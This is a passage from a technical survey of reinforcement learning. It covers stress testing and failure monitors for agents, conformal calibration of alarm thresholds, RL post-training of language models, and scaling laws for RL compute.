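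In *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018), Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues applied this to a prototype of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots how to avoid other aircraft. They searched 100 simulated encounters and found a near-collision in 18. Random simulation found none in the same computing time. The encounters began in positions likely to lead to trouble and the search then chose the pilots' manoeuvres, so the 18% is not a collision rate. They also searched for encounters where only ACAS X or only its predecessor failed, and found 28 near-collisions that occurred only with ACAS X and 39 that occurred only with its predecessor.

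The search for failures can also use deep RL. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) reports that deep RL found more probable failures than the tree search used for aircraft, and found them more efficiently. However, stress testing tends to find accidents the vehicle couldn't have avoided and to keep finding the same kind, as Corso, Du and colleagues point out in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (2019). When they added knowledge about driving to the search, it found a wider range of failures.

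### When a search finds nothing

In the other 82 aircraft encounters, Lee and colleagues could not tell whether a near-collision was impossible or the search had missed it. A search that finds no failures does not bound the failure rate as the 3/n rule does, because its tests are not a random sample of the conditions the agent will face.

Suppose engineers fix the car's problem with sharp bends, but it now crashes on half of all wet tracks, which make up 4% of the total. A predictor trained on old crashes might select 300 dry tracks with sharp bends, and the car could pass every test while failing in 2% of normal episodes. In 300 random tests, the chance of seeing no crash would be only about 0.2%. Importance weights don't fully solve this problem. If the predictor gives wet tracks a very low chance of failure, the tests will rarely include them, and the estimated failure rate will usually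 be too low. Uesato and colleagues suggest running random tests alongside the targeted ones, which at most doubles the amount of testing.

### Why most alarms can be false

An accurate monitor can still be wrong nearly every time it raises an alarm. Suppose an agent fails in one of every 1,000 episodes. A monitor detects 95% of the failures but also raises a false alarm in 5% of successful episodes. In 100,000 episodes:

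- 100 episodes fail, and the monitor raises an alarm in 95 of them.
- 99,900 episodes succeed, and the monitor raises an alarm in 4,995 of them.

Only 95 of the 5,090 alarms, about 2%, are real. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.1%. Whether 2% is acceptable depends on what has to happen after each alarm. A warehouse robot could pause for a second each time, but an operator who had to investigate 50 false alarms for each real one might soon stop paying attention.

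### Unfamiliar inputs and disagreement

Most monitors calculate a score at each step and raise an alarm when it passes a threshold. One common score measures how unfamiliar the agent's input is, for example by its distance from the inputs seen in normal operation. Another, *ensemble disagreement*, is the variance in several networks' predictions of what will happen next. Each network is trained on a different random selection of the normal data. Because these selections are similar, the predictions should agree in familiar situations, but they may differ elsewhere.

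Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026), in *OOD-RL-Bench*, tested eight such detectors on a DQN agent that had learned to land a simulated spacecraft. They fitted the detectors to 30 normal episodes and then introduced nine types of fault, each a third of the way through an episode. Ensemble disagreement averaged an AUROC of 0.72, meaning a step after the fault scored higher than the same step of a normal episode about 72% of the time. The best detector, at 0.87, compared the actual next state with predictions that took the agent's action into account.

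The detector with the best AUROC was also the slowest to raise an alarm. It took an average of 272 of the 334 steps that remained after the fault (counting episodes without an alarm as 334), while ensemble disagreement took 132. It was slow because its threshold was the highest score seen in normal validation data. A lower threshold would give earlier warnings but more false alarms. With thresholds set to catch 95% of the steps after a fault, even the best detector flagged 38% of normal steps on average. Results also depended on the fault. Random sensor noise was almost perfectly detectable, but no detector had an AUROC above 0.64 when the fault changed the effect of the main engine.

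A robot can succeed in unfamiliar conditions, so a detector that flags anything unfamiliar can raise false alarms. For example, a robot that has never seen a striped tablecloth may still pick up the cup on it. In one set of robot tests, a detector based only on how far images were from familiar ones raised an alarm in 76% of successful episodes.

An agent can also fail on familiar inputs. Suppose the exit and the goal in the three-cell corridor swap places, and the agent observes only which cell it is in, so every input is still familiar. The networks in an ensemble trained on the old corridor will all predict that going right leads to the reward, so their disagreement is zero even as the agent walks out of the exit. Networks trained on similar data can share the same mistake, so their agreement doesn't show that they are right. *Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks* (2026)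 argues that confidence in each action also doesn't reliably predict whether a robot's whole episode will succeed, and instead calibrates predictions on episodes whose outcomes are known.

### Unexpected value errors

A monitor can also check whether events are going as well as the agent's value network predicted. *To Err is Robotic* (2024) compares the value of the previous state with the reward just received plus the discounted value of the current state. If a robot grasps a handle that turns out to be slippery, the value drops unexpectedly, which suggests the robot should try another approach.

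This check can detect a failure too late to prevent it. In the altered corridor, the value network predicts a return of 1 in every cell. The prediction looks correct after the first two steps, and the error appears only on the third, when the agent has already left without a reward.

Errors can also cancel out. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* points out that the check measures the difference between the errors at successive states, not the size of either. If every value is too high by 10 and γ = 0.99, the discrepancy at each step is only 10 − 9.9 = 0.1.

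### Setting the threshold by conformal calibration

*Conformal calibration* chooses an alarm threshold with a guaranteed limit, α, on the rate of false alarms. It works with any score:

1. Run the finished policy and collect n successful episodes that played no part in training the monitor.
2. Record the highest score in each episode.
3. Sort these n scores from lowest to highest.
4. Set the threshold at the score in position k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up.
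5. In use, raise an alarm the first time the score exceeds the threshold.

With 50 episodes and α = 5%, k is 49, so the threshold is the second-highest score. If a new successful episode comes from the same conditions, its highest score is equally likely to take any of the 51 places in the combined ranking. It exceeds the threshold only if it ranks in the top two, which has a probability of 2/51, or 3.9%. On average over possible calibration sets, at least 95% of successful episodes will therefore pass without an alarm, which is called the *coverage guarantee*.

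Guaranteeing a low false-alarm rate requires a lot of data. For α = 5%, k is larger than n when there are fewer than 19 episodes, so no finite threshold guarantees that rate. In the earlier example, making half of the alarms real would take a false-alarm rate of about 0.1%, which would require more than 1,000 successful episodes.

The guarantee limits false alarms but not missed failures. A monitor that produced random scores would have the same guarantee and would miss nearly every failure. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) notes that guaranteeing detection would also require calibration data from failures. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) calibrates a monitor on robot actions that spilled a bottle, so its guarantee limits missed spills.

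Calibration data must also resemble deployment, so the guarantee is least reliable when conditions change, which is when operators most need an alarm. The formal condition is *exchangeability*, which means that the order of the calibration and new episodes carries no information. A change in lighting that raises every score could cause an alarm in every successful episode. *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* (2025) found that coverage missed its 90% target in nearly all tested cases, including with a version of the method designed to tolerate limited shifts. In a study of tabular data from before and during the COVID-19 pandemic, *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) reports coverage near 90% in validation but as low as 12% after conditions changed.

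### Failure predictors on learned robots

*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) tested a monitor called FIPER on five tasks, including folding a rope and pushing a chair. The robots learned their policies by imitating human demonstrations, not by reinforcement learning. FIPER raises an alarm only if the robot's observations are unfamiliar and its sampled plans are unusually scattered. The table gives FIPER's average results with three kinds of threshold. Detection time is a share of the maximum episode length.

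| Threshold | Failures detected | False alarms in successful episodes | Average detection time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal, constant | 59% | 13% | 45% |
| Conformal, varying over time | 72% | 16% | 47% |
| Simple, varying over time | 91% | 35% | 30% |

The threshold with the best detection rate has no conformal guarantee. If only one episode in 1,000 failed, fewer than 0.3% of that threshold's alarms would correspond to real failures. The conformal thresholds also gave more false alarms than the 1% to 10% they were set to allow. This is unsurprising, because the tests included deliberately altered conditions, and Römer and colleagues used the same episodes to train and calibrate the monitor.

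A monitor can detect a failure early in an episode and still give no warning. An alarm 30% of the way through is too late if the robot dropped the object at 20%. A monitor can also score well just by waiting, because successful episodes usually end when the robot finishes, while failed ones continue to the time limit.

In *EgoOddball*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested this by replacing FIPER's score with a clock that counts steps and uses no sensors. The table gives *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of failures detected and the share of successes without an alarm. Guessing scores 0.5. The last column includes only episodes still running at a quarter of the maximum length and only alarms raised by then, so the clock would score exactly 0.5.

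| Task | Clock | FIPER | FIPER at one quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting blocks | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.55 |
| Stacking blocks | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.60 |
| Pushing a T-shape | 0.97 | 0.71 | 0.53 |
| Folding a rope | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.67 |
| Pushing a chair | 1.00 | 0.97 | Too few episodes |

The clock matches or beats FIPER on four of the five tasks, but it does so by raising its alarms late, and it is never significantly better on a measure that rewards early detection. FIPER therefore provides some early information, but much less than its overall accuracy suggests. Li and colleagues conclude that nobody has yet shown that such monitors give useful warning before a failure begins, or that acting on their alarms helps.

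Evidence on policies trained by reinforcement learning is more encouraging but comes from simpler tasks. The monitor in *SMARLA* (2023) predicted all 99 safety violations in a pole-balancing task, all 132 in a hill-climbing car task, and 40 of 59 in simulated highway driving. Its predictions became accurate roughly halfway through an episode.

*SafeFall* (2025) reports a predictor that detects a humanoid robot's fall 410 milliseconds before impact, so that the robot can protect itself as it lands. The predictor misclassifies fewer than 0.1% of stable states as falls, but this rate applies to single moments, not whole episodes. At 50 checks per second, an error rate of 0.05% would produce a false alarm every 40 seconds on average.

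## What changes when training starts from a pretrained language model?

In most of the experiments so far, the network started with random weights. A language model starts reinforcement learning already trained on a vast amount of text to predict the next *token*, which is a word or part of one. Developers then train this *base model* on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics questions with known answers or code that must pass tests.

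### Text as an environment

*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) describes text generation as an MDP. The state is the prompt plus the tokens written so far, and each action adds one token. The horizon is the maximum length of the response, and the only reward comes from the checker at the end. Transitions are deterministic, and only one sequence of tokens leads to each state, so the environment is a tree.

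Exploration is possible because the base model already gives very little probability to nearly all of the tree of possible token sequences, which is far too large to search at random. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, choosing tokens at random would produce a particular 20-token solution with a probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰. Even if a trillion other wordings were also correct, the chance of producing a correct one would be only about 10⁻⁸⁸. A base model that gives each correct token a probability of 0.7 produces that particular solution about once in 1,250 attempts (0.7²⁰).

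Even a success rate of about one in a thousand gives the model little to learn from. *Group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), a common variant of PPO, samples a group of responses to the same prompt. It calculates each response's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If every response fails, all the rewards are equal and every advantage is zero. With a success probability of 0.001 and groups of 16, every response fails in 98.4% of groups (0.999¹⁶), so only about 1.6% of groups give any learning signal.

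The signal becomes more frequent as the model improves. When the model succeeds on 1% of attempts, about 15% of groups contain a success, and at 10% about 81% do. A training run can therefore seem stuck for a long time and then improve quickly, or it can stay stuck until the budget runs out.

### Coverage

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, measure how well a base model prepares for this search. Let π be a policy that gives good responses and π̂ the base model. The *coverage profile* is

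$$\text{Cov}_N(\pi \,\|\, \hat\pi) = \mathbb{P}\left[\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\hat\pi(y \mid x)} \ge N\right],$$

where x is a random prompt and y is π's response to it. This is the share of good responses that the base model is at least N times less likely to give than π is. Despite the name, a lower value means better coverage.

Chen and colleagues prove that a low value is necessary and sufficient for *best-of-N* sampling, which draws N responses and keeps the best. The usual measure of pretraining, *cross-entropy*, can give a different ranking. It is the average of −ln π̂(y | x), so lower is better. Suppose each problem has one correct response and π always gives it:

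| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the correct response | 0.01 on every problem | 0.9 on 90% of problems, 10⁻⁹ on the rest |
| Cross-entropy | 4.6 | 2.2 |
| Cov₁₀ | 100% | 10% |
| Cov₁₀₀₀ | 0% | 10% |

Model B has the better cross-entropy and does much better with a few attempts. But with 1,000 attempts per problem, model A solves almost all of them, while model B still fails on a tenth. In a graph-reasoning experiment, Chen and colleagues found that coverage could get worse during training while the KL divergence from the data, which differs from cross-entropy only by a constant, kept falling.

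Chen and colleagues use the *coverage principle* to explain why pretraining nevertheless tends to produce good coverage. Predicting the next token also improves coverage, and coverage improves faster than cross-entropy. For example, if an outcome has a probability of 0.001, there is a 61% chance that 500 examples will not include it. A model that copies the observed frequencies then gives the outcome a probability of zero, which makes its cross-entropy infinite even though it covers 99.9% of cases. Cross-entropy for a whole response also tends to grow with the response's length, while Chen and colleagues' main bound on coverage does not.

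That bound assumes that some model in the class matches the training data's distribution exactly and that training finds the best-fitting model. For ordinary gradient descent on a simpler class of models, Chen and colleagues find that coverage again depends on length unless the training method rescales the gradients. The data must also contain good responses to the task. Researchers generally cannot calculate a real model's coverage profile, because it depends on the unknown distribution that produced the text. The proof that coverage is necessary and sufficient applies to best-of-N. For GRPO, Chen and colleagues say only that some form of coverage is thought to be necessary.

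### What the base model saves

Reinforcement learning on text requires generating responses and checking them. In *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025) prove that when coverage is poor, training must generate more responses but need not check more of them.

Foster and colleagues define the best policy as the one that maximises reward minus a penalty for moving away from the base model. They measure coverage by C, the largest factor by which this policy raises the probability of any response. If the base model gives the best response a probability of one in a million and the best policy almost always gives it, C is about a million. They also assume that differences in reward are a weighted sum of d features of each response.

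Under these assumptions, an algorithm that explores strategically can learn from a number of checks that depends on d and the desired accuracy but not on C. However, it must generate at least about C responses, up to a limit set by the penalty. In the hardest case, a single hidden response earns a high reward. The algorithm must either sample from the base model until that response appears or search through possible weights, which takes time exponential in d.

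Their algorithm, SpannerSampling, nearly achieves both limits:

1. It samples many pairs of responses from the base model, but sends a pair to the checker only if its features differ enough from those already checked.
2. It estimates the feature weights from the results.
3. It generates more responses from the base model, keeps those with high predicted rewards more often, checks them and updates the weights.

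Tuyls, Foster and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models*, tried a similar idea on real models. They average the network's internal activations over a response to get a feature vector h, and reward novelty with the bonus

$$h^\top \Big(\lambda I + \sum_j h_j h_j^\top\Big)^{-1} h,$$

where the sum covers the comparison responses and λ is a small constant. If each response had its own separate feature, the bonus would be 1/(λ + N) after N appearances, much like the count-based bonuses that strategic algorithms use in small environments. Activations let the bonus treat two wordings of the same idea as similar.

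After GRPO training with this bonus, a 7-billion-parameter model solved as many problems from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, with 80 attempts per problem as it did with 256 after ordinary GRPO. When Tuyls and colleagues used the bonus only to choose which finished responses to check, it often reduced the number of checks but not the computation needed to generate responses. The theory predicts this, because a bonus can't select a response that the model never generates.

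### The base-model barrier

In *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026) ask how many checks a policy-gradient method needs when only a completely correct response earns a reward. They assume that each prompt has one correct response of T tokens, drawn from a vocabulary of A tokens, and that training changes only the network's last layer. They also assume a *margin* ρ, meaning that some set of weights gives the correct next token a score at least ρ higher than any other token's when the earlier tokens are correct.

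If the base model gives the correct response a probability of α, a variant of policy gradient can raise that probability to 1 − ε with about (1/α + 1/ε)/ρ² checks, ignoring logarithmic factors. With ε = 0.05 and ρ = 0.1, this is about 100,000 checks for α = 0.001 and 100 billion for α = 10⁻⁹.

The average error over all prompts depends on the problems the base model finds hardest. Let Q(ε) be the *likelihood quantile*, the probability that the base model gives the correct response at the boundary of its worst share ε of prompts. An error of ε then takes about

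$$\frac{1}{\rho^2}\left(\min\left\{\frac{1}{Q(\varepsilon)},\, A^T\right\} + \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\right)$$

checks. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu prove that no algorithm can do much better in the worst case. They also prove that pretraining can't always avoid the problem. With n labelled examples, standard pretraining reaches an error of about 1/(nρ²). For the hardest data, any model that such pretraining could produce is no better than random play on the prompts that would have to be solved to go much lower. Reinforcement learning then needs about Aᵀ checks to make further progress.

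This seems to contradict Foster and colleagues, whose method needs few checks even with poor coverage, but the two results assume different rewards. Their method assumes the reward is a weighted sum of features, so the reward for a mediocre response provides information about the best one. A wrong answer provides no such information when the reward is 1 for the exact answer and 0 for everything else.

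*Process rewards*, which score a response while the model is still writing it, remove the barrier. If the checker reports after every token whether the response is correct so far, the model can solve one position at a time, as R-MAX does with the combination lock. The Aᵀ in the formula then becomes T × A. With 100,000 possible tokens at each of 20 steps, that is 2 million instead of 10¹⁰⁰. But a reliable checker for unfinished responses is much harder to build than a program that compares final answers.

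On the MATH500 benchmark, the post-trained model Qwen3-8B had a higher likelihood quantile than its base model except on the hardest problems, where both had an estimated quantile of zero. This fits the theory but doesn't prove that the barrier is the cause. In practice, training also changes the network's features, so training on easier problems could make the model more likely to solve harder ones. The worst-case theorem shows only that this improvement isn't guaranteed.

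### Changing the base model before training

Clay and colleagues directly tested the role of the starting probability by training models to produce a particular film quotation. They used supervised training to make the quotation more likely in one copy of each model and almost impossible in another, then trained every copy with a reward for the exact quotation. The table gives the probability of producing the quotation before and after reinforcement learning.

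| Model | Probability raised first | Unmodified | Probability lowered first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 42.8% → 100% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| Qwen2-7B | 28.8% → 99.6% | 3.5% → 99.9% | 0% → 0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 14.0% → 98.7% | 0.48% → 10.0% | 0% → 0% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 8.0% → 92.5% | 0.31% → 0.71% | 0% → 0% |

The largest unmodified model learned nothing because it never produced the quotation, while smaller models that sometimes produced it improved. Qwen2-7B made no visible progress for 40 training steps and then learned the task almost perfectly.

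But the starting probability doesn't determine the result on its own. In a second experiment, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved a particular AIME problem in 3.9% of attempts, slightly above Qwen2-7B's starting rate on the quotation. Training with a reward for the correct answer raised this only to 10.2%. At 3.9%, almost half of all groups of 16 attempts would include at least one correct answer, so a complete lack of reward signal can't explain why improvement stalled.

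Rewarding partial progress had a much larger effect. When another language model gave credit for five intermediate parts of the solution, the success rate rose to 92.2%. Clay and colleagues conclude that detailed rewards can teach behaviour that has a vanishingly small probability in the base model, but their results support only a weaker conclusion. The model that reached 92.2% solved the problem once in 26 attempts before this training, and the copy whose probability of solving it had been lowered to zero stayed at zero even with partial credit. However, that copy learned some of the intermediate steps, and the supervised training that suppressed the answer may have damaged it in other ways. The researchers also based the partial rewards on a known solution to this one problem, which they wouldn't have for an unsolved one.

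### Predicting gains from the parts of a solution

A model may rarely produce a complete solution even when it can perform every step. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) therefore proposes measuring, before training, both how often the model produces a complete solution and how reliably it performs each step separately.

The test used two operations on five-digit strings. One moves the first digit to the end, and the other adds 3 to the first digit, keeping only the last digit of the sum. Applied in that order, they turn 12345 into 23451 and then 53451. Qu trained three small models on one or both operations, sometimes adding examples that combined them, and then applied the same GRPO procedure to each. A model received the reward only if it got an entire sequence of two to four operations right. The table gives success rates on new problems, with one attempt per problem, before and after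 GRPO.

| Earlier supervised training | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First operation only | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| First operation, 100 combinations | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| First operation, 300 combinations | 0.3% → 17% | 0.1% → 23% | 0.5% → 40% |
| Both operations | 0% → 0% | 0% → 48% | 0% → 0% |
| Both operations, 100 combinations | 6% → 45% | 55% → 98% | 5% → 31% |
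| Both operations, 300 combinations | 75% → 99% | 96% → 99% | 19% → 87% |

In 17 of the 18 cases, GRPO helped if the model could already solve at least one of the 150 test problems in 64 attempts each, and did not help otherwise. The exception was Gemma trained on both operations, which improved despite solving none of the test problems beforehand. It had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once, which was apparently enough for GRPO to work. A sample of test problems can therefore miss successes that matter in training.

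Measuring the separate steps was less useful. All three models trained on both operations performed each one almost perfectly, but two of them learned nothing from GRPO. The models trained on the first operation and 300 combinations improved, although they almost always failed the second operation when tested on it alone. Qu acknowledges that these experiments don't show that measuring steps adds anything to measuring full solutions. The experiments also involve only small models and an artificial task. The rule predicts whether training will help, but not by how much.

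### Does random play have useful values here?

*Random Policy Valuation is Enough for LLM Reasoning with Verifiable Rewards* proves that the random policy's values are enough to choose optimal actions when the final answer is either right or wrong, so it seems to offer a way to avoid much of this difficulty.

The paper illustrates this with three-letter strings made from A, B, C and D. Four of these strings earn a reward, and only one of the four, ACD, begins with A. After A, choosing C earns an average reward of 1/4 if the last letter is random, and choosing any other letter earns 0, so a few dozen random attempts are enough to find the right letter.

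The theorem doesn't give the number of attempts this takes in general. For the 20-token solution, the correct first token has a value of 10⁻⁹⁵ under random play, and a wrong one has a value of 0. An agent would need about 10⁹⁵ attempts to detect the difference. The effective horizon takes this number of attempts into account.

A second theorem covers an agent that samples actions instead of always taking the best one. A *temperature* controls how random its choices are. At a temperature of 1, the value used in the paper's experiments, the theorem's guarantee is vacuous for a large vocabulary. If 99,999 of the 100,000 possible first tokens rule out a correct answer, the guaranteed success rate is at most 0.003%, even if the remaining token always leads to a correct answer.

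The practical algorithm, ROVER, works differently from both theorems. It explores by sampling responses from the pretrained language model it is training, not from random play. It represents a token's value by how much the token's log-probability has changed since the last round of sampling. The random policy appears in the update rule, which averages the next token's values over the whole vocabulary.

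With Qwen3-8B-Base, ROVER solved 30.6% of AIME 2024 problems on the first attempt, compared with 20.8% for the best of four rival methods and 11.5% for the base model. With a 4-billion-parameter model, its average lead over the best rival across seven benchmarks was only 1.2 percentage points. These results support the algorithm, but they aren't evidence that random-play values are easy to estimate.

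### New abilities or sharper old ones?

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning adds abilities to the base model or merely *sharpens* it, raising the probability of correct responses it could already give. Much of the evidence uses *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds.

Suppose a base model solves each of ten problems in 5% of attempts. After training, it solves six of them in 90% of attempts and never solves the other four. Its pass@1 has risen from 5% to 54% because it solves those six more reliably, but its pass@256 has fallen from almost 100% to 60% because it can no longer solve the other four.

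Qu describes several studies on each side. Yue and colleagues found in 2025 that models trained with reinforcement learning outperform their base models when given few attempts, but that the base models often catch up when given many. ROVER's comparisons show the same pattern for standard methods. On AIME 2025, a GRPO variant did worse than the base model when each had more than four attempts.

Clay and colleagues provide further evidence of sharpening by training with random rewards, which contain no information about the right answer. Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B this way on 100 mathematics prompts still improved its mathematics scores, probably because the model gives some answers more often than others, so those answers collect more rewards by chance. The same kind of training reduced OLMo 3's score on a set of school mathematics problems from 86% to about 32%.

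By contrast, Yuan and colleagues trained models on separate functions and found that reinforcement learning could teach them to combine the functions in ways they hadn't seen. In Qu's own experiment, GRPO raised one model's pass@64 from 7% to 32%, an increase that a fall in range can't explain. ROVER's pass@256 on three competitions was higher than the base model's and 16.8 percentage points higher than the best rival's.

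Neither kind of result completely settles the question. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would get a given problem right at least once in 256 attempts about 23% of the time. Some of a base model's success with many attempts may therefore be luck. Conversely, a language model normally gives every possible response some probability, so a critic can always describe an improvement as sharpening. If training raises a solution's probability from 10⁻⁸ to 0.5, the base model could already produce that solution, but a few thousand samples would almost certainly not have included it.

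The disagreement is easier to resolve when the number of attempts is stated. Within a few hundred attempts, standard training with right-or-wrong rewards often makes a model more reliable without widening the range of problems it can solve. Training that preserves variety, rewards novelty or first teaches the model some complete solutions can widen that range as well.

### A failure that disappeared in six months

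Language models can also learn an unfamiliar environment without any change to their weights. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of turn-based puzzle games, tests this by giving an agent no instructions, so it must work out the rules and the goal. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), which introduced the benchmark in March, bases its score on how efficiently an agent uses its actions compared with people. People can solve every game. *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark* (Buntz, 2026) reports that the best of the leading models tested at launch scored 0.50%.

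Part of the problem was the test setup. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) reported that the same GPT-5.6 model scored about three times as high when the software kept the model's earlier reasoning and condensed long histories.

In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported a newer model's results under two setups. The standard setup carries forward only the notes that the model writes. The other, a *provider adapter*, also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and condenses long histories.

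| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 100% with an adapter by December. With the adapter and maximum effort, it used fewer actions than the typical person on 96% of levels. At low effort, it scored either 17.5% or 98.0%, depending on what it could remember.

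None of these comparisons isolates the effect of reinforcement learning. GPT-6 Astra differs from the models tested in March in more than one way, and the July improvement involved no training. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes a smaller system in more detail. The system scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard using an open model, running for nine hours on one graphics processor without internet access. The agent tests guesses about a game's rules in short bursts of actions and saves what it learns in files. It has no learned exploration policy, and its weights don't change in response to the test games. One selected version used weights trained by reinforcement learning, but loaded them only after six hours. Frieder attributes the system's performance to many choices of design, training and computation working together.

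## Can small training runs predict large ones?

Reinforcement learning alone took 100,000 hours of graphics-processor time (GPU-hours) for the language model DeepSeek-R1-Zero, according to *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025). Few laboratories can afford to compare algorithms at that scale. Researchers can instead measure performance in smaller runs and fit a *scaling law*, a curve that relates performance to computation, data or model size, to forecast the result of a larger run.

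Many scaling laws are *power laws*, in which every tenfold increase in a resource divides the remaining error by the same factor. If the error falls from 40% to 20% when computation grows from 1 unit to 10, the law forecasts 10% at 100 units. No theorem guarantees this forecast, and two measurements can't test the law because a curve with two adjustable constants will always fit them. A proper test fits the curve to smaller runs and compares its forecast with the results of the largest ones.

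Scaling laws became popular in pretraining, where they can also fail. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) fitted them to language models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested them on models with up to 268 million. Trying only 4 or 16 combinations of settings at each size produced no usable law, but trying 256 produced an accurate one. Small models are harder to tune. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of random settings came close to the best result, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. Reinforcement learning adds difficulties because results vary more between seeds and the training data change with the policy.

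### Trading data for computation

Agents that learn a Q-function can trade computation for data through the *updates-to-data ratio*, σ, which is the number of network updates per step of interaction. Rybkin, Nauman and colleagues (2025), in *Value-Based Deep RL Scales Predictably*, measured how much data agents needed to reach a given return at different ratios. For simulated robots in the DeepMind Control benchmark, they fitted

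$$D(\sigma) = D_{\min}\left(1 + \left(\frac{\sigma}{0.45}\right)^{-0.74}\right),$$

where D_min is the amount of data needed however many updates the agent makes. One update per step requires 1.55 times D_min and four updates require 1.20 times D_min, which is 23% less data.

The computation needed is proportional to the product of the ratio, the amount of data and the batch size (the number of stored transitions in each update). Frequent updates make the network overfit its stored data, so Rybkin and colleagues also fitted a rule that shrinks the batch as the ratio rises. For a simulated running cheetah, the rule reduces the batch from 560 transitions to 288 when the ratio goes from one to four. Training then uses 23% less data but about 1.6 times as much computation. A similar rule lowers the learning rate.

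They also fitted a law for dividing a total budget between data and computation. Under this law, the best ratio of updates to data falls by about 70% for every tenfold increase in the budget, so agents with larger budgets should collect more data and reuse it less.

Rybkin and colleagues studied 12 tasks from DeepMind Control, OpenAI Gym and Isaac Gym, using a different algorithm on each benchmark. They left the two largest budgets out of one fit, and the two ratios that needed the most data or computation out of others. They call the resulting forecasts reliable, but they show the match in plots and don't give an overall extrapolation error. The budget test was also fairly modest, because the held-out targets were returns of 700 and 800 on a scale from 0 to 1,000.

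Network size complicates these rules. Fu, Rybkin and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal Scaling for Value-Based Deep RL*, found that increasing the batch size soon made small networks worse at predicting values on unseen transitions, while large networks could use much larger batches. This happened mainly because small networks produce poor training targets. Even a large separate network predicted badly when trained on a small network's targets. The best batch size for a small network is therefore a poor choice for a large one unless it is adjusted with a fitted rule.

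### A curve with a ceiling

A power law suits an error that keeps shrinking towards a known limit. Khatri and colleagues instead wanted to forecast a language model's *pass rate*, the share of its answers that are correct, when they didn't know where it would level off. They used an S-shaped curve, or *sigmoid*:

$$R_C = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}.$$

R₀ is the pass rate at the start, and R_C is the pass rate after C GPU-hours. A is the ceiling the curve approaches, C_mid is the point at which the model has made half its total gain, and B controls how steeply the curve rises.

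For ScaleRL, the recommended recipe, the fitted values were A = 0.61, B = 1.92 and C_mid = 2,542. Suppose the model starts with a pass rate of 0.30, so its total gain is 0.61 − 0.30 = 0.31. After 5,000 GPU-hours, (2,542/5,000)^1.92 is about 0.27, so the model has made 1/1.27, or 79%, of that gain. Its pass rate is then 0.30 + 0.79 × 0.31, or about 0.54.

A version with a batch size of 2,048 instead of 768 had a higher ceiling, 0.645, but a much later midpoint, 10,909 GPU-hours, and a B of 1.70. With the same assumed start, the two curves give these pass rates:

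| GPU-hours | Batch size 768 | Batch size 2,048 |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 54% | 37% |
| 20,000 | 60% | 55% |
| 50,000 | 61% | 62% |
| 100,000 | 61% | 64% |

Someone who compared pass rates after 5,000 hours would choose the smaller batch, which is worse in the long run. The ceilings differ by 3.5 percentage points, more than the 2-point margin that Khatri and colleagues derived from three repeated runs. Korkmaz found similar reversals on Atari.

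In their largest test, they fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of training for an 8-billion-parameter model, and it closely matched the results up to 100,000. For a larger model, Llama-4 Scout, they fitted the first 16,000 hours and forecast up to 45,000. Both forecasts cover the later part of the same run, so a developer would already have completed a third to a half of the training. This helps a developer decide whether to continue a run, but it is much weaker than predicting a large run from a separate small one.

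The fitted curves also helped Khatri and colleagues separate design choices that raise the ceiling from those that only speed up learning. They began with a basic recipe similar to GRPO and changed one choice at a time. Computing the network's last layer at higher numerical precision raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. At lower precision, the program that generates responses and the program that trains on them give slightly different probabilities to the same token, which distorts the updates. Two newer loss functions also raised the ceiling considerably. Reducing the time processors spent waiting for one another mainly sped up learning, and changing how the advantages were scaled had little effect.

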